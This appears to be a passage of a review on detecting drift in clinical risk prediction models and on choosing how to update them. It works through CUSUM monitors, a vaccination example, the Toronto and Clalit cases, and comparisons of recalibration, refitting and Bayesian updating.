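A cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor tracks a model's performance by adding up its prediction errors until the total is too large to be due to chance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to clinical risk models in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*.

1. For each patient, subtract the predicted risk p from the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Someone with a predicted risk of 5% contributes 0.95 if they fall ill and −0.05 if they stay well.
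2. After each new patient t, add up the contributions from every possible starting patient s, and keep the largest total, ignoring its sign: C(t) = max over s of |Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)|, where i runs from s to t.
3. Simulate many sets of outcomes in which the predicted risks are correct, and calculate C for each set.
4. Choose a limit that only 10% of the simulated runs cross at any time during the monitoring period, and raise an alarm if the real C crosses it.

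The method tries every starting point, so years of accurate predictions don't dilute the errors that follow a change. The 10% false-alarm rate covers the whole monitoring period, however often someone looks at the chart. Feng and colleagues' full version lets the limit vary over time and can also detect changes that depend on the predicted risk.

The simulations in step 3 require knowing how well calibrated the model was at the start. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere has to estimate this from its own first patients. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the false-alarm rate was above 10% when the initial sample was small and approached 10% as the sample grew.

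A CUSUM raises an alarm but does not directly show which predictions are wrong. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, maintain a calibration curve, which gives the observed risk at each level of predicted risk. Each new patient's outcome adjusts the curve slightly, so it reflects recent outcomes without anyone refitting it. A second component monitors the gap between predicted and observed risk over a window of recent patients that grows while the gap is stable. The system reports drift when the gap is larger in the newer part of the window than in the older part by more than chance would explain. The newer part also suggests which data to use for updating the model.

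Both methods can be used only once outcomes are known. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival for hospitalized* describes models of 28-day survival among Covid-19 patients in New York, so the monitor's data were at least four weeks old. The monitor checked calibration in windows of 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 at a time. That window size is reasonable for hospital patients with a dangerous disease, but 2,000 people from the population in the vaccination example would have only about 17 cases in a winter.

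### Monitoring the vaccination campaign

In the vaccination example, the service vaccinated 90% of the high-risk group, and severe cases fell from 860 to 500. An input monitor that doesn't track vaccination status can't detect this change, because people have the same ages and diagnoses as before. The distribution of predictors P(X) is unchanged, while the risk for given predictors has fallen. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on age would raise an alarm 5% of the time, but only by chance. Monitoring the predictions wouldn't help either, because a locked model gives the same predictions for the same inputs.

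Some methods estimate how common the outcome is from the predictions alone, and the campaign defeats these too. Black box shift estimation assumes a pure prevalence shift, in which people who fall ill have the same characteristics as before. Suppose the model flags the high-risk group, 10% of the population. Before the campaign, it flagged 58.1% of those who became severely ill and 9.58% of those who did not. If the share flagged today is q, the estimated prevalence is

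(q − 9.58%) / (58.1% − 9.58%)

After the campaign, q is still 10% and the estimate is still about 0.9%, but the real figure has fallen from 0.86% to 0.5%. The method fails because the people who now fall ill have different characteristics from those who fell ill before, and most of them come from the middle group.

Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, also concluded, for sepsis models, that monitoring the distribution of predictors alone is not enough. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the related example of a model of Covid-19 deaths trained on patients from before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk afterwards.

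A service could monitor vaccination status even if the model doesn't use it. The monitor would detect that the vaccinated share of the whole population had risen from zero to 9%. But it would raise the same alarm for a vaccine that had no effect, because the number of people vaccinated doesn't measure their risk.

A performance monitor would easily detect the change in the whole population. The campaign reduced the number of cases by 360, whereas chance would typically move it by about 29 in either direction if the model were still correct. A single general practice is too small to detect the change reliably. The model predicts 8.6 cases in a practice of 1,000 people with the same mix. Such a practice now averages 5, but it would have five or fewer about 14% of the time even if nothing had changed.

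A stricter rule reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. If the practice raised an alarm only at three cases or fewer, the false-alarm rate would be about 3%, but it would detect the fall in only 27% of winters. If five such practices pooled their data, the expected total would be 43 cases and the actual average would be 25. An alarm at 31 or fewer would then detect the fall about 90% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. One practice could collect the same amount of data over five winters, but by then vaccine protection and circulating strains would have changed.

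An alarm would not identify the cause, since a mild influenza season can also reduce cases. To check whether vaccination explains the fall, the service could multiply each vaccinated person's predicted risk by one minus the vaccine's effectiveness. With 80% effectiveness, this adjustment lowers the expected number of cases to 500. The effectiveness figure has to come from another study, because an estimate chosen to make the totals match would hide any other drift.

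### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical*, tested an input monitor on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a neural network on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict, each day, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Its 91 predictors included laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data.

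To choose a detector, they added artificial shifts to the data, such as random noise and swapped predictors, and compared several methods. The best one applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the outputs of a model trained on the earlier or original group of patients. They then tested it on real differences between groups and on changes over time.

| Comparison | Did the detector find a shift? |
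|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more at younger ages |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Community hospital model used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| Academic hospital model used at community hospitals | No |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP or D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Covid-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
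| Two-week windows in April 2020 | Yes |

The two directions of transfer can give different results because the detector compares a model's outputs, and each direction uses a different model. The detector may have missed the troponin shift for a similar reason, since a better test would barely change the model's outputs if the model gave troponin little weight. BNP and D-dimer are blood tests used mainly for suspected heart failure and blood clots, respectively, and their shifts were changes in the number of tests staff ordered. The paper dates one of these changes to 2015 and the other to 2018, but is inconsistent about which came first.

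Detection of the pandemic shift depended on the time window. A comparison of the whole period showed no shift, while a 14-day window showed one during the first wave and lockdown. However, short windows produce more false alarms. The team checked daily from March 2019 to August 2020, and over those 550 days a test at the 5% level would flag about 27 days by chance. These would tend to cluster, because windows one day apart share 13 of their 14 days. A 1% threshold, which worked best for deciding when to update the model, would reduce the number to about five or six.

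Subasri and colleagues call the detected shifts harmful because the AUROC or a related measure of discrimination fell. Some of the falls were large in particular patient groups. The AUROC dropped by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. The published margins of error come from training the model five times with different random starting values, so they don't measure how much of each fall could be due to small numbers of patients.

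The study is good evidence that a detector that doesn't use outcome data can find some shifts that matter. It is weaker evidence that the detector would work in routine use, because most of the comparisons involved groups or periods that the team already expected to differ. It also evaluated discrimination but not calibration, which usually deteriorates first.

### A new laboratory test kit

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, discovered without looking for it. Clalit used a model with 48 predictors to estimate chronic patients' risk of hospital admission over the next year, and nurses followed up more often with the patients at highest risk. Clalit's developers had trained the model on data from January 2018 to January 2019.

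In mid-2023, Clalit's input monitor detected a change in patients' latest values of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissues release. An investigation found that the laboratory had switched to a new test kit in March. The distribution changed gradually over the next 18 months because the model used each patient's most recent result and patients had their next LDH tests at different times.

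A performance monitor would not have had a full year of outcomes after the switch until March 2024, and it might never have detected anything because the effect was small. When the team ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit, risk scores after 18 months differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. These figures don't show how many patients received the wrong follow-up, or how many harmless alarms Clalit's staff had to investigate before this one.

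The case still shows that input monitoring can point to a cause, which is its main practical strength. After an alarm about one laboratory value, staff can start by investigating that value, whereas a fall in the AUROC could have dozens of explanations.

Noori and colleagues also report an alarm that was probably false. At an intensive care unit in Bern, they used a CUSUM to track the difference in AUROC between men and women for a model that predicts circulatory failure. In early February 2026, the difference reached 0.31 and the CUSUM briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. The team attribute the spike to small numbers. The pilot included 64 women over 114 days, about ten in each 18-day period, and the monitor took its baseline from only two such periods.

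### When a detected shift is harmful

A statistical test can show that something has changed, but whether the change harms anyone depends on how the clinic uses the predictions. The same shift can lower one measure of performance, leave another unchanged and have no effect on patients.

| Change | Input monitor | Performance monitor | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination campaign, status not recorded | Silent | Alarm if there are enough cases | First doses still go to the right people |
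| Clalit's new LDH kit | Alarm | Probably silent | Probably small |
| Low-risk patients stop coming to the clinic | Alarm | AUROC falls, calibration unchanged | None at a fixed risk threshold |
| Vaccine protection wanes, dates not recorded | Silent | Alarm if there are enough cases | People may miss a booster they need |

Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for a shift and for harm. One test asks whether the data have changed. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that clinicians choose in advance:

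M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before release and M₁ is its performance now. If the AUROC was 0.80 and τ is 0.05, the test raises an alarm only if there is evidence that the AUROC is now below 0.75. An alarm means that the fall is larger than clinicians were prepared to accept, and a trivial change no longer triggers one just because the sample is large.

Setting a tolerance is clearly better than testing for any change. But the test assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a small clinic will usually pass. The practice with 1,000 patients could have a badly miscalibrated model and never collect enough cases to prove it. A safer test would assume that the model is inadequate and require evidence that its performance is within the tolerance. Many small sites would fail for lack of data, but this would at least show that the model's performance there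 is unknown.

Collecting outcomes takes a lot of work when someone has to review each patient's records. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative patients for review, or using a substitute that is available sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They acknowledge that substitutes can drift too. For example, a billing code may stop matching the diagnosis it once represented.

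They prefer hypothesis tests to models that update themselves continuously, partly because constant updating can follow random fluctuations and makes it hard to tell which version a doctor used. They also prefer the tests to Bayesian methods, which calculate the probability that a change has occurred but require assumptions about drift that hospitals can rarely justify. They argue for these preferences but do not compare the methods on hospital data.

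*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) counts a shift only if a model fitted to newer data significantly outperforms the old one. This excludes changes that no update could fix, such as a clinic losing its low-risk patients. The definition is useful for testing whether refitting would improve accuracy, but it does not protect against the retraining trap, because a model refitted after the vaccination campaign predicts cases better than the old one.

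Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. After the campaign, a model with a corrected intercept would pass a test of the overall observed-to-expected ratio while predicting twice the real risk for the high-risk group. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical models between 2014 and 2023, monitored performance in the whole population because that is current practice. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated among patients with particular characteristics, though this splits the already scarce outcomes into even smaller groups.

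Recent work on medical images distinguishes more carefully between detectable shifts and harmful ones. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used a simulation to compare three detectors based on deep learning. They were concerned with products built on data from many kinds of clinic but used mainly in hospitals with poorer images. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) evaluated monitors for chest X-rays that don't require outcome data, and treated whether a shift is detectable, relevant to the task or harmful as separate questions. For example, a new scanner might change the brightness of every image without affecting the model's diagnoses.

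### When staff treat the patients a model flags

Performance monitoring can be misleading even when many outcomes have been recorded. If treatment works, a model that correctly predicts untreated risk will appear to overestimate risk, as in the vaccination campaign.

Monitoring only untreated patients is the obvious correction, but their AUROC can rise or fall even when the model is as accurate as before. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Weighting each untreated patient by the chance of going untreated could correct for this, as in the studies of unvaccinated patients, but Feng and colleagues doubt that hospitals can estimate those chances well enough while trust is changing.

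One proposed method compares patients who have the same predicted risk. If 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% used to have the outcome, that share should stay at 40% however many such patients doctors treat. A CUSUM on untreated patients can then detect a real change in calibration if one of two conditions holds.

Drift can be detected from untreated patients under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat does not depend on anything else that affects their untreated risk. The analyst can relax this condition by adjusting for other recorded factors that influence doctors' decisions. The second allows doctors to use information missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, suppose untreated patients with a prediction of 40% always have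 a real risk five percentage points below that of everyone with the same prediction. If the untreated patients' risk falls from 35% to 25%, the whole group's risk has also fallen by ten points. The monitor has to measure changes in risk itself, because a constant difference in percentage points is not constant in log-odds.

Rising vaccine coverage can break both conditions. In the earlier example of sturdy and frail people, the average risk of those still unvaccinated rose from 5.2% to 6.5% as mainly sturdy people got vaccinated. A monitor that follows unvaccinated people could raise an alarm, although no individual's risk without vaccination had changed.

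Feng and colleagues' simulations show that doctors' trust in a model can also delay the detection of drift. In one scenario, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This delayed detection little when the model had become inaccurate for both low- and high-risk patients, because the errors were still visible among untreated low-risk patients. Detection took much longer when the model had become inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, because hardly any of them went untreated. In a separate test, a change in doctors' decisions that masked the drift reduced the chance of detecting it by 30% in the worst case.

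Retraining can also delay or prevent the monitor's alarm. After a large simulated shift, regular retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a small shift, retraining often corrected the model before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm, and the monitor raised one in fewer than half of the runs. Missing an alarm this way is a good result if the retrained model estimates the right risk. The team also applied the method to real surgical records, using a model that predicts postoperative nausea and vomiting. The monitor raised an alarm for the locked version during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

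Acting on a model's predictions may trigger a monitor that checks its inputs for drift. In the Bern pilot, staff had a 74% chance of ordering another lactate test within four hours after an alert, compared with 60% at other times. Lactate is one of the model's inputs, so if the alerts prompted the extra tests, they also changed the data that an input monitor would check. Noori and colleagues caution that staff may have ordered the tests because they had independently noticed the deterioration that set off the alert.

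If staff treat almost all high-risk patients, no calculation can recover what would have happened to them without treatment. Feng and colleagues suggest warning staff against relying too heavily on the model, or holding out a random group where this is ethical. Without these measures, the vaccination campaign may leave little information. In a practice of 1,000 people, 90% coverage leaves ten unvaccinated people in the high-risk group, and on average those ten would have one case in total every two winters.

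## Comparisons of ways to update a model

When a service finds that a model has drifted, it can change one number in the formula, change all of them, or build a new model. Most comparisons favour small changes, largely because recent data rarely contain enough outcomes to support larger ones. But small changes cannot correct every kind of drift, and they fail after the vaccination campaign.

### From a new intercept to a full rebuild

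The old model gives a patient the log-odds L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. The table lists the possible updates, from smallest to largest.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | What the service needs for recent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | a + L | 1 | Old predictions and outcomes |
| New intercept and slope | a + sL | 2 | Old predictions and outcomes |
| Refitting | c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ | k + 1 | Every predictor and the outcome |
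| Added predictor z | Any of the above, plus dz | One more | The same, plus z |
| Full rebuild | A new formula, perhaps of another type | Often many more | As much data as for a first model |

A new intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. A new slope also stretches or shrinks the differences between patients. Neither changes the order of patients by predicted risk (as long as the slope is positive), so recalibration cannot improve discrimination.

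*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applies three of these updates to a model of the chance of having a baby through IVF. The original weight for ICSI, in which an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg, was 0.216. Updating the intercept does not change this weight. Updating the slope multiplies every weight by about 0.75, which reduces the one for ICSI to 0.161. Refitting changes the ICSI weight to −0.006, so the advantage of ICSI disappears, and the weight for male infertility changes sign.

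### Updating the model after the campaign

After the vaccination campaign, the original model predicts 860 cases, but 500 occur. The table compares the real average risk in each group with the predictions after each update.

| | Real average | Original model | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 1.4% | 5% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Middle group | 1% | 1% | 0.58% | 0.69% | 1% |
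| Low-risk group | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| Total cases | 500 | 860 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The new intercept lowers everyone's predicted log-odds by about 0.56. All 360 prevented cases were in the high-risk group, but this correction lowers the number of cases predicted in that group by only 207. It subtracts the other 153 from the number predicted among people whose risk has not changed.

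Changing the slope as well gives log-odds of −2.07 + 0.63L. The model now has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1, a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1, yet its predictions are wrong in all three groups. Refitting corrects the group averages but leads to the retraining trap.

Adding vaccination status repairs the model with a single new number. If v is 1 for vaccinated people and 0 for everyone else, the formula becomes

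log-odds = L − 1.65v

The updated model predicts 5% for unvaccinated high-risk people, 1% for vaccinated ones, and 500 cases in total. The old intercept and weights stay the same because nothing about unvaccinated people has changed.

The service needs cases among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people to estimate the vaccine's effectiveness. The high-risk group has 90 cases among the vaccinated and 50 among the unvaccinated, which is enough to place effectiveness between about 72% and 86%. At 99% coverage there would be only five cases among the unvaccinated, and the range would widen to 52% to 92%. A single practice of 1,000 people has too few unvaccinated high-risk patients for a usable estimate.

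The service can learn more by keeping L fixed and using unvaccinated people in the other groups to check the overall level of risk. This assumes that the old model still correctly describes how much more at risk an unvaccinated high-risk person is than an unvaccinated person in the middle group.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) simulated a similar problem. A new treatment went to the oldest people first and, in one version, to anyone with a condition that 5% of the population had. In the smaller datasets, with 1,000 new patients a month, refitting with treatment as a predictor was possible in only 5%, 25% and 32% of simulations in three successive quarters. In larger datasets that followed about 10,000 people continuously, it was possible in 97%, 99.5% and 65%. The fall in the third quarter occurred because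 hardly anyone with the condition was still untreated.

When refitting was impossible, the team kept the previous model, so in the smaller datasets refitting gave worse calibration than resetting the baseline level of risk, even though only refitting could account for the treatment. The best method was Bayesian updating, which starts from the old weights and moves each one only as far as the new data justify. Its calibration intercepts stayed within 0.04 of zero, while those for refitting ranged from −0.45 to −0.85. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the team generated survival times from the same type of distribution that the method assumes.

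### Letting a test choose the update

A closed testing procedure chooses the smallest update that fits the new data about as well as refitting does. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes it as a series of likelihood ratio tests. The test statistic is twice the difference between two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the observed outcomes.

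1. Compare the original model with the refitted one. If the difference could be due to chance, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the model that has a new intercept with the refitted one. If the difference could be due to chance, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the model that has a new intercept and slope with the refitted one. If the difference could be due to chance, change those two numbers.
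4. Otherwise, refit.

The order of the tests keeps the chance of an unnecessary update at about 5%. The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the vaccination campaign in populations of different sizes, assuming that cases occur in exactly the expected proportions. A statistic above the limit counts as a real difference.

| People in the new data | Original against refitted (limit 7.8) | New intercept against refitted (limit 6.0) | New intercept and slope against refitted (limit 3.8) | Choice |
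|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 | | | Keep the original |
| 2,500 | 9.4 | 4.9 | | New intercept |
| 5,000 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 3.5 | New intercept and slope |
| 100,000 | 377 | 194 | 70 | Refit |

The drift is the same in every row, but the procedure's choice depends on the amount of data. With the most data, it selects the refitted model, which falls into the retraining trap. The procedure cannot add vaccination status, because adding predictors is not one of its options. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, which used the procedure on models of death after heart valve replacement, also treats new predictors as a separate matter.

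### Lung transplants and the cost of too few deaths

The United States allocates donor lungs partly by using a model of one-year survival after a transplant. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) fitted a version of this model to 2,853 transplants from 2007 to 2009, then tested five strategies for updating it on 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015. One-year mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second.

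The table shows the results of updating every quarter, using patients from either the latest quarter or the latest eight quarters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Strategy | AUROC, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | Brier score, one quarter | AUROC, eight quarters | Slope, eight quarters | Brier score, eight quarters |
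|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| New intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.80 | 0.113 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.92 | 0.113 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.116 | 0.600 | 0.64 | 0.114 |
| Refitting | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.602 | 0.76 | 0.113 |

Refitting on one quarter's data made the model worse than leaving it alone. It ranked patients by risk less accurately, and its slope of 0.02 means that the differences between its predictions were almost meaningless. This happened because each quarter had only about 60 deaths, too few to estimate 15 numbers reliably. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) that the model uses as a predictor, so those quarters provided no information about its weight. With eight quarters of data,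 or about 480 deaths, refitting performed almost as well as recalibration.

Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that every updating method improved the Brier score, which overstates the result for quarterly refitting. Its overall score matched the unchanged model's to three decimal places, and its improvement was not statistically significant.

Closed testing did not prevent the problem. On single quarters of data, it kept the current model 12 times but selected refitting five times. Schnellinger's team find this worrying because a refitted model is unstable when data are scarce. Jenkins and colleagues had noted the same tendency in earlier work and took it as support for continual updating. The transplant results favour the more cautious interpretation of Schnellinger's team.

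The gains from recalibration were also modest. Giving every patient the same predicted risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115, better than the unchanged model and only slightly worse than the recalibrated ones. The predictors do little to identify who will die, so any update could help mainly by correcting the overall level of predicted risk. Refitting might do more for a model with stronger predictors.

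The timing is also unrealistic. The study updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a hospital would have to wait a year to learn which of the first quarter's patients had survived.

### Covid-19 deaths in New York

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival for hospitalized* tested three models, built with data from patients admitted in the first weeks of the pandemic, on 25,677 later admissions. The models were the hospital group's own survival calculator, a logistic regression and boosted trees. Whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points, the system updated the model. To allow for the delay in observing outcomes, it used the new version only after the 28-day follow-up had ended.

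| Average gap, in percentage points | Hospital group's model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| New intercept | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| New intercept and slope | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Refitting, same predictors | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Refitting, predictors chosen again | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A new intercept removed most of the error. This makes sense because mortality had fallen by 12.1 percentage points, from 23.0% among the early patients to 10.9% among the later ones, which is close to the unchanged models' gap between predicted and observed mortality. Little error remained for the more complicated updates to correct, and reselecting the predictors lowered the boosted trees' AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736.

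Over a wide range of decision thresholds, the unchanged models had a negative net benefit, meaning that doctors would have done better without them, while the updated models generally had a positive one. However, the researchers chose the size of the data window and the trigger for updating using results up to November 2021, a span that includes most of the test period, so a new hospital should expect slightly worse performance.

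Assuming that outcomes were known immediately made the results look too good. The paper makes the same criticism of the transplant study, where the delay in learning outcomes would have been a year rather than four weeks.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, another New York study, found that changing the intercept and slope together generally worked better than changing the intercept alone.

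### What the wider literature found

The transplant and New York results fit the findings of an earlier review. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found only 15 clinical studies that had tried to correct drift over time. All 11 that examined calibration reported that it had deteriorated. Only three of the 12 that examined discrimination reported that it had deteriorated, and those three used data from the same Boston hospital.

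Every kind of update preserved calibration, but some did not preserve discrimination. Refitting and Bayesian updating often improved calibration no more than recalibration did. Most of the studies in the review used logistic regression, so they provide less evidence about how to update neural networks.

When the Boston hospital changed its record-keeping system, refitting the model on the previous year's data helped, and so did having clinicians group the old and new variables by what they measured. Automatically translating the codes did not help. The clinicians could make the old and new records comparable because they knew what had changed, whereas recalibration could only have adjusted the predictions afterwards.

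*Effect of model updating strategies on the performance* illustrates how hard it can be to show that refitting improves discrimination. The study tested diabetes models in South Africa, and only one did better on validation after refitting. Its c-statistic rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the gain could easily be due to chance.

### When updating makes a model worse

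In Tanner's simulations with a constant event rate, every method of updating left the model slightly less well calibrated than no update, because an update can only add noise when nothing has changed. When the event rate fell from 5% to 2% a year, all the methods helped, and regular updates did better overall than a single one.

Updating can also make a model worse when conditions change quickly. Tanner and colleagues fitted a model of Covid-19 death to a million general-practice records from England and elsewhere in Britain during the first wave, then updated it every three months. Like the original QCovid, it predicted the risk of catching the virus and dying of it. The table gives the calibration intercept of each version in the three months after its update. Negative values mean the model predicted too many deaths.

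| Tested on | No update | New baseline risk | Refitting | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The figure of 3.16 means that roughly 24 times as many people died as predicted. The team had reset the baseline on data from late summer and early autumn, when few people were dying, and then tested the model on the winter wave. Refitting and Bayesian updating did much better that winter, probably because those versions included regional infection rates as a predictor, which resetting the baseline could not add.

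By spring 2021, every updated version was worse calibrated than the original. The refitted model predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the unchanged model about 1.6 times as many. Infections were falling and vaccination was spreading, but none of the models included vaccination status. The unchanged model probably did best because the level of risk in the first wave happened to be closer to that of early 2021, so this result doesn't support leaving models unchanged.

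Bayesian updating also ranked patients poorly once, after the first update, when its c-statistic was 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the unchanged model. The team had taken the starting weights from a model that let baseline risk vary over time and used them in one that assumed it was constant. A later team could easily make this mistake if it had the published formula but not the original data.

### How much old data to keep

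Older data make an estimate more precise but bias it towards past conditions. Suppose a hospital has 240 deaths a year and the odds of death fall by 5% a year. The hospital resets its model's intercept using data from the most recent window, and the average patient in those data dates from the middle of the window.

| Length of window | Typical chance error | Error from being out of date |
|---|---|---|
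| 3 months | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 6% | 2.5% |
| 2 years | 5% | 5% |
| 4 years | 3% | 10% |

A window of one or two years gives the smallest combined error. Having to wait a year for outcomes would raise every figure in the last column by about five percentage points and favour a shorter window, as would faster drift. Refitting needs a longer window because it estimates many more values from the same number of deaths.

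The best window for the overall level of risk is therefore often shorter than the best window for the weights. Jenkins and colleagues describe a method that estimates the weights from all the available data and then resets the baseline using only recent patients. The method suits diseases in which survival is steadily improving but the same characteristics still matter. In the shingles survey, by contrast, the researchers shortened the window for the whole model, which reduced the overprediction with little effect on discrimination.

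Bayesian updating discounts old data gradually. Each update starts from the previous weights but treats them as less certain, dividing their variance by a forgetting factor, ξ, between 0 and 1. At ξ = 0.9, the value Tanner's team used, old information counts for a tenth less after each update and about half as much after seven. Their simulation results barely changed for any value between 0.5 and 0.99, but results might be more sensitive to ξ under less stable conditions. The method is slow. One update on a million records took 12 to 24 hours.

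Keeping all the old data may also protect better against feedback than refitting on recent data alone, as it did in simulations that Guo and colleagues cite. The likely benefit arises because the model has influenced a smaller share of the records.

### How often to update

The best update frequency depends on the method. In the transplant study, recalibration worked best every three or six months, and calibration was clearly worse with updates every two years. Refitting worked better every year than every three months, because each update then used data on four times as many deaths. With refitting every two years, the AUROC was higher still, but one measure of calibration had begun to worsen.

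A fixed schedule is simple, but it produces unnecessary updates. The transplant study's recalibration strategies made 24 updates in six years, while closed testing made 12 with the same data. Fewer updates are easier to manage when each one needs approval and doctors must learn about it. The New York system updated only when the calibration error crossed its limit. This avoids unnecessary updates but requires enough recent outcomes to measure the error.

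### Preparing for drift in advance

Another approach is to try to build a model that will need fewer updates. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this, ADAPT, which assumes that future patterns will resemble mixtures of past and present ones.

ADAPT first fits a separate model to each past year and to the current year. If β₁ to β_L are the past weights and β₀ the current ones, a possible future model is

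β = w₀β₀ + w₁β₁ + … + w_Lβ_L

where the shares w are not negative and add up to 1. The method keeps only the mixtures that predict reasonably well on current patients whose data it has set aside. It then chooses the weights whose worst error across those possible futures is smallest. Hospitals can contribute past models without sharing patients' records.

Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The records covered 2005 to 2021, a period that included the ICD coding change and the pandemic. When they trained models on earlier years and tested them on 2020, the average AUROC was 0.881 for ADAPT, 0.846 for a model fitted to all the data up to the training year, and 0.829 for one fitted only to the training year.

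They also measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing disappeared as the model aged. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.65% of it and the model fitted to all earlier data had lost 12.1%. Those losses would lower a starting AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.78 and 0.76, respectively. ADAPT also ranked patients best when the team moved the models to Duke University's health system.

These results are encouraging, but they cover discrimination and not calibration. The team selected 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, so the predicted probabilities would need correcting before anyone could use them as absolute risks. The team did not test whether recalibration would still be necessary.

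In the worked example, ADAPT would not have predicted the effect of the first vaccination campaign, because it combines models from earlier years, when nobody was vaccinated. Xiong's team acknowledge that unprecedented events need other methods.

### Whether to look for the cause first

All these comparisons judge an update by how well the updated model predicts the next patients' outcomes. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong place to start. They define reflexive recalibration as adjusting a model because its predictions are off, without asking why.

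The main example is a model of cancer recurrence built at Hospital A. Its predictions are wrong at Hospital B because pathologists there grade tumours differently. Recalibrating the model for Hospital B makes sense if B will keep its way of grading. If B is about to adopt A's method, the original model is the better choice, because the recalibrated one will soon be wrong. The calibration figures are identical in both cases, so they can't show which model to use.

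Knowing the cause of a model's error can also help other hospitals. One prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, which found more cancers. Any hospital that has made the same change can expect the same error without running its own study. Swaminathan and colleagues contrast this with recalibrating models at every site, which others have called for but they consider impractical. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of those units have fewer than five beds.

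Two dementia models still overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones after researchers had reset the intercept. The models came from a younger population, in which weight and cholesterol had a different relation to dementia. As in the vaccination example, correcting the total number of predicted cases did not correct the predicted risks for individuals.

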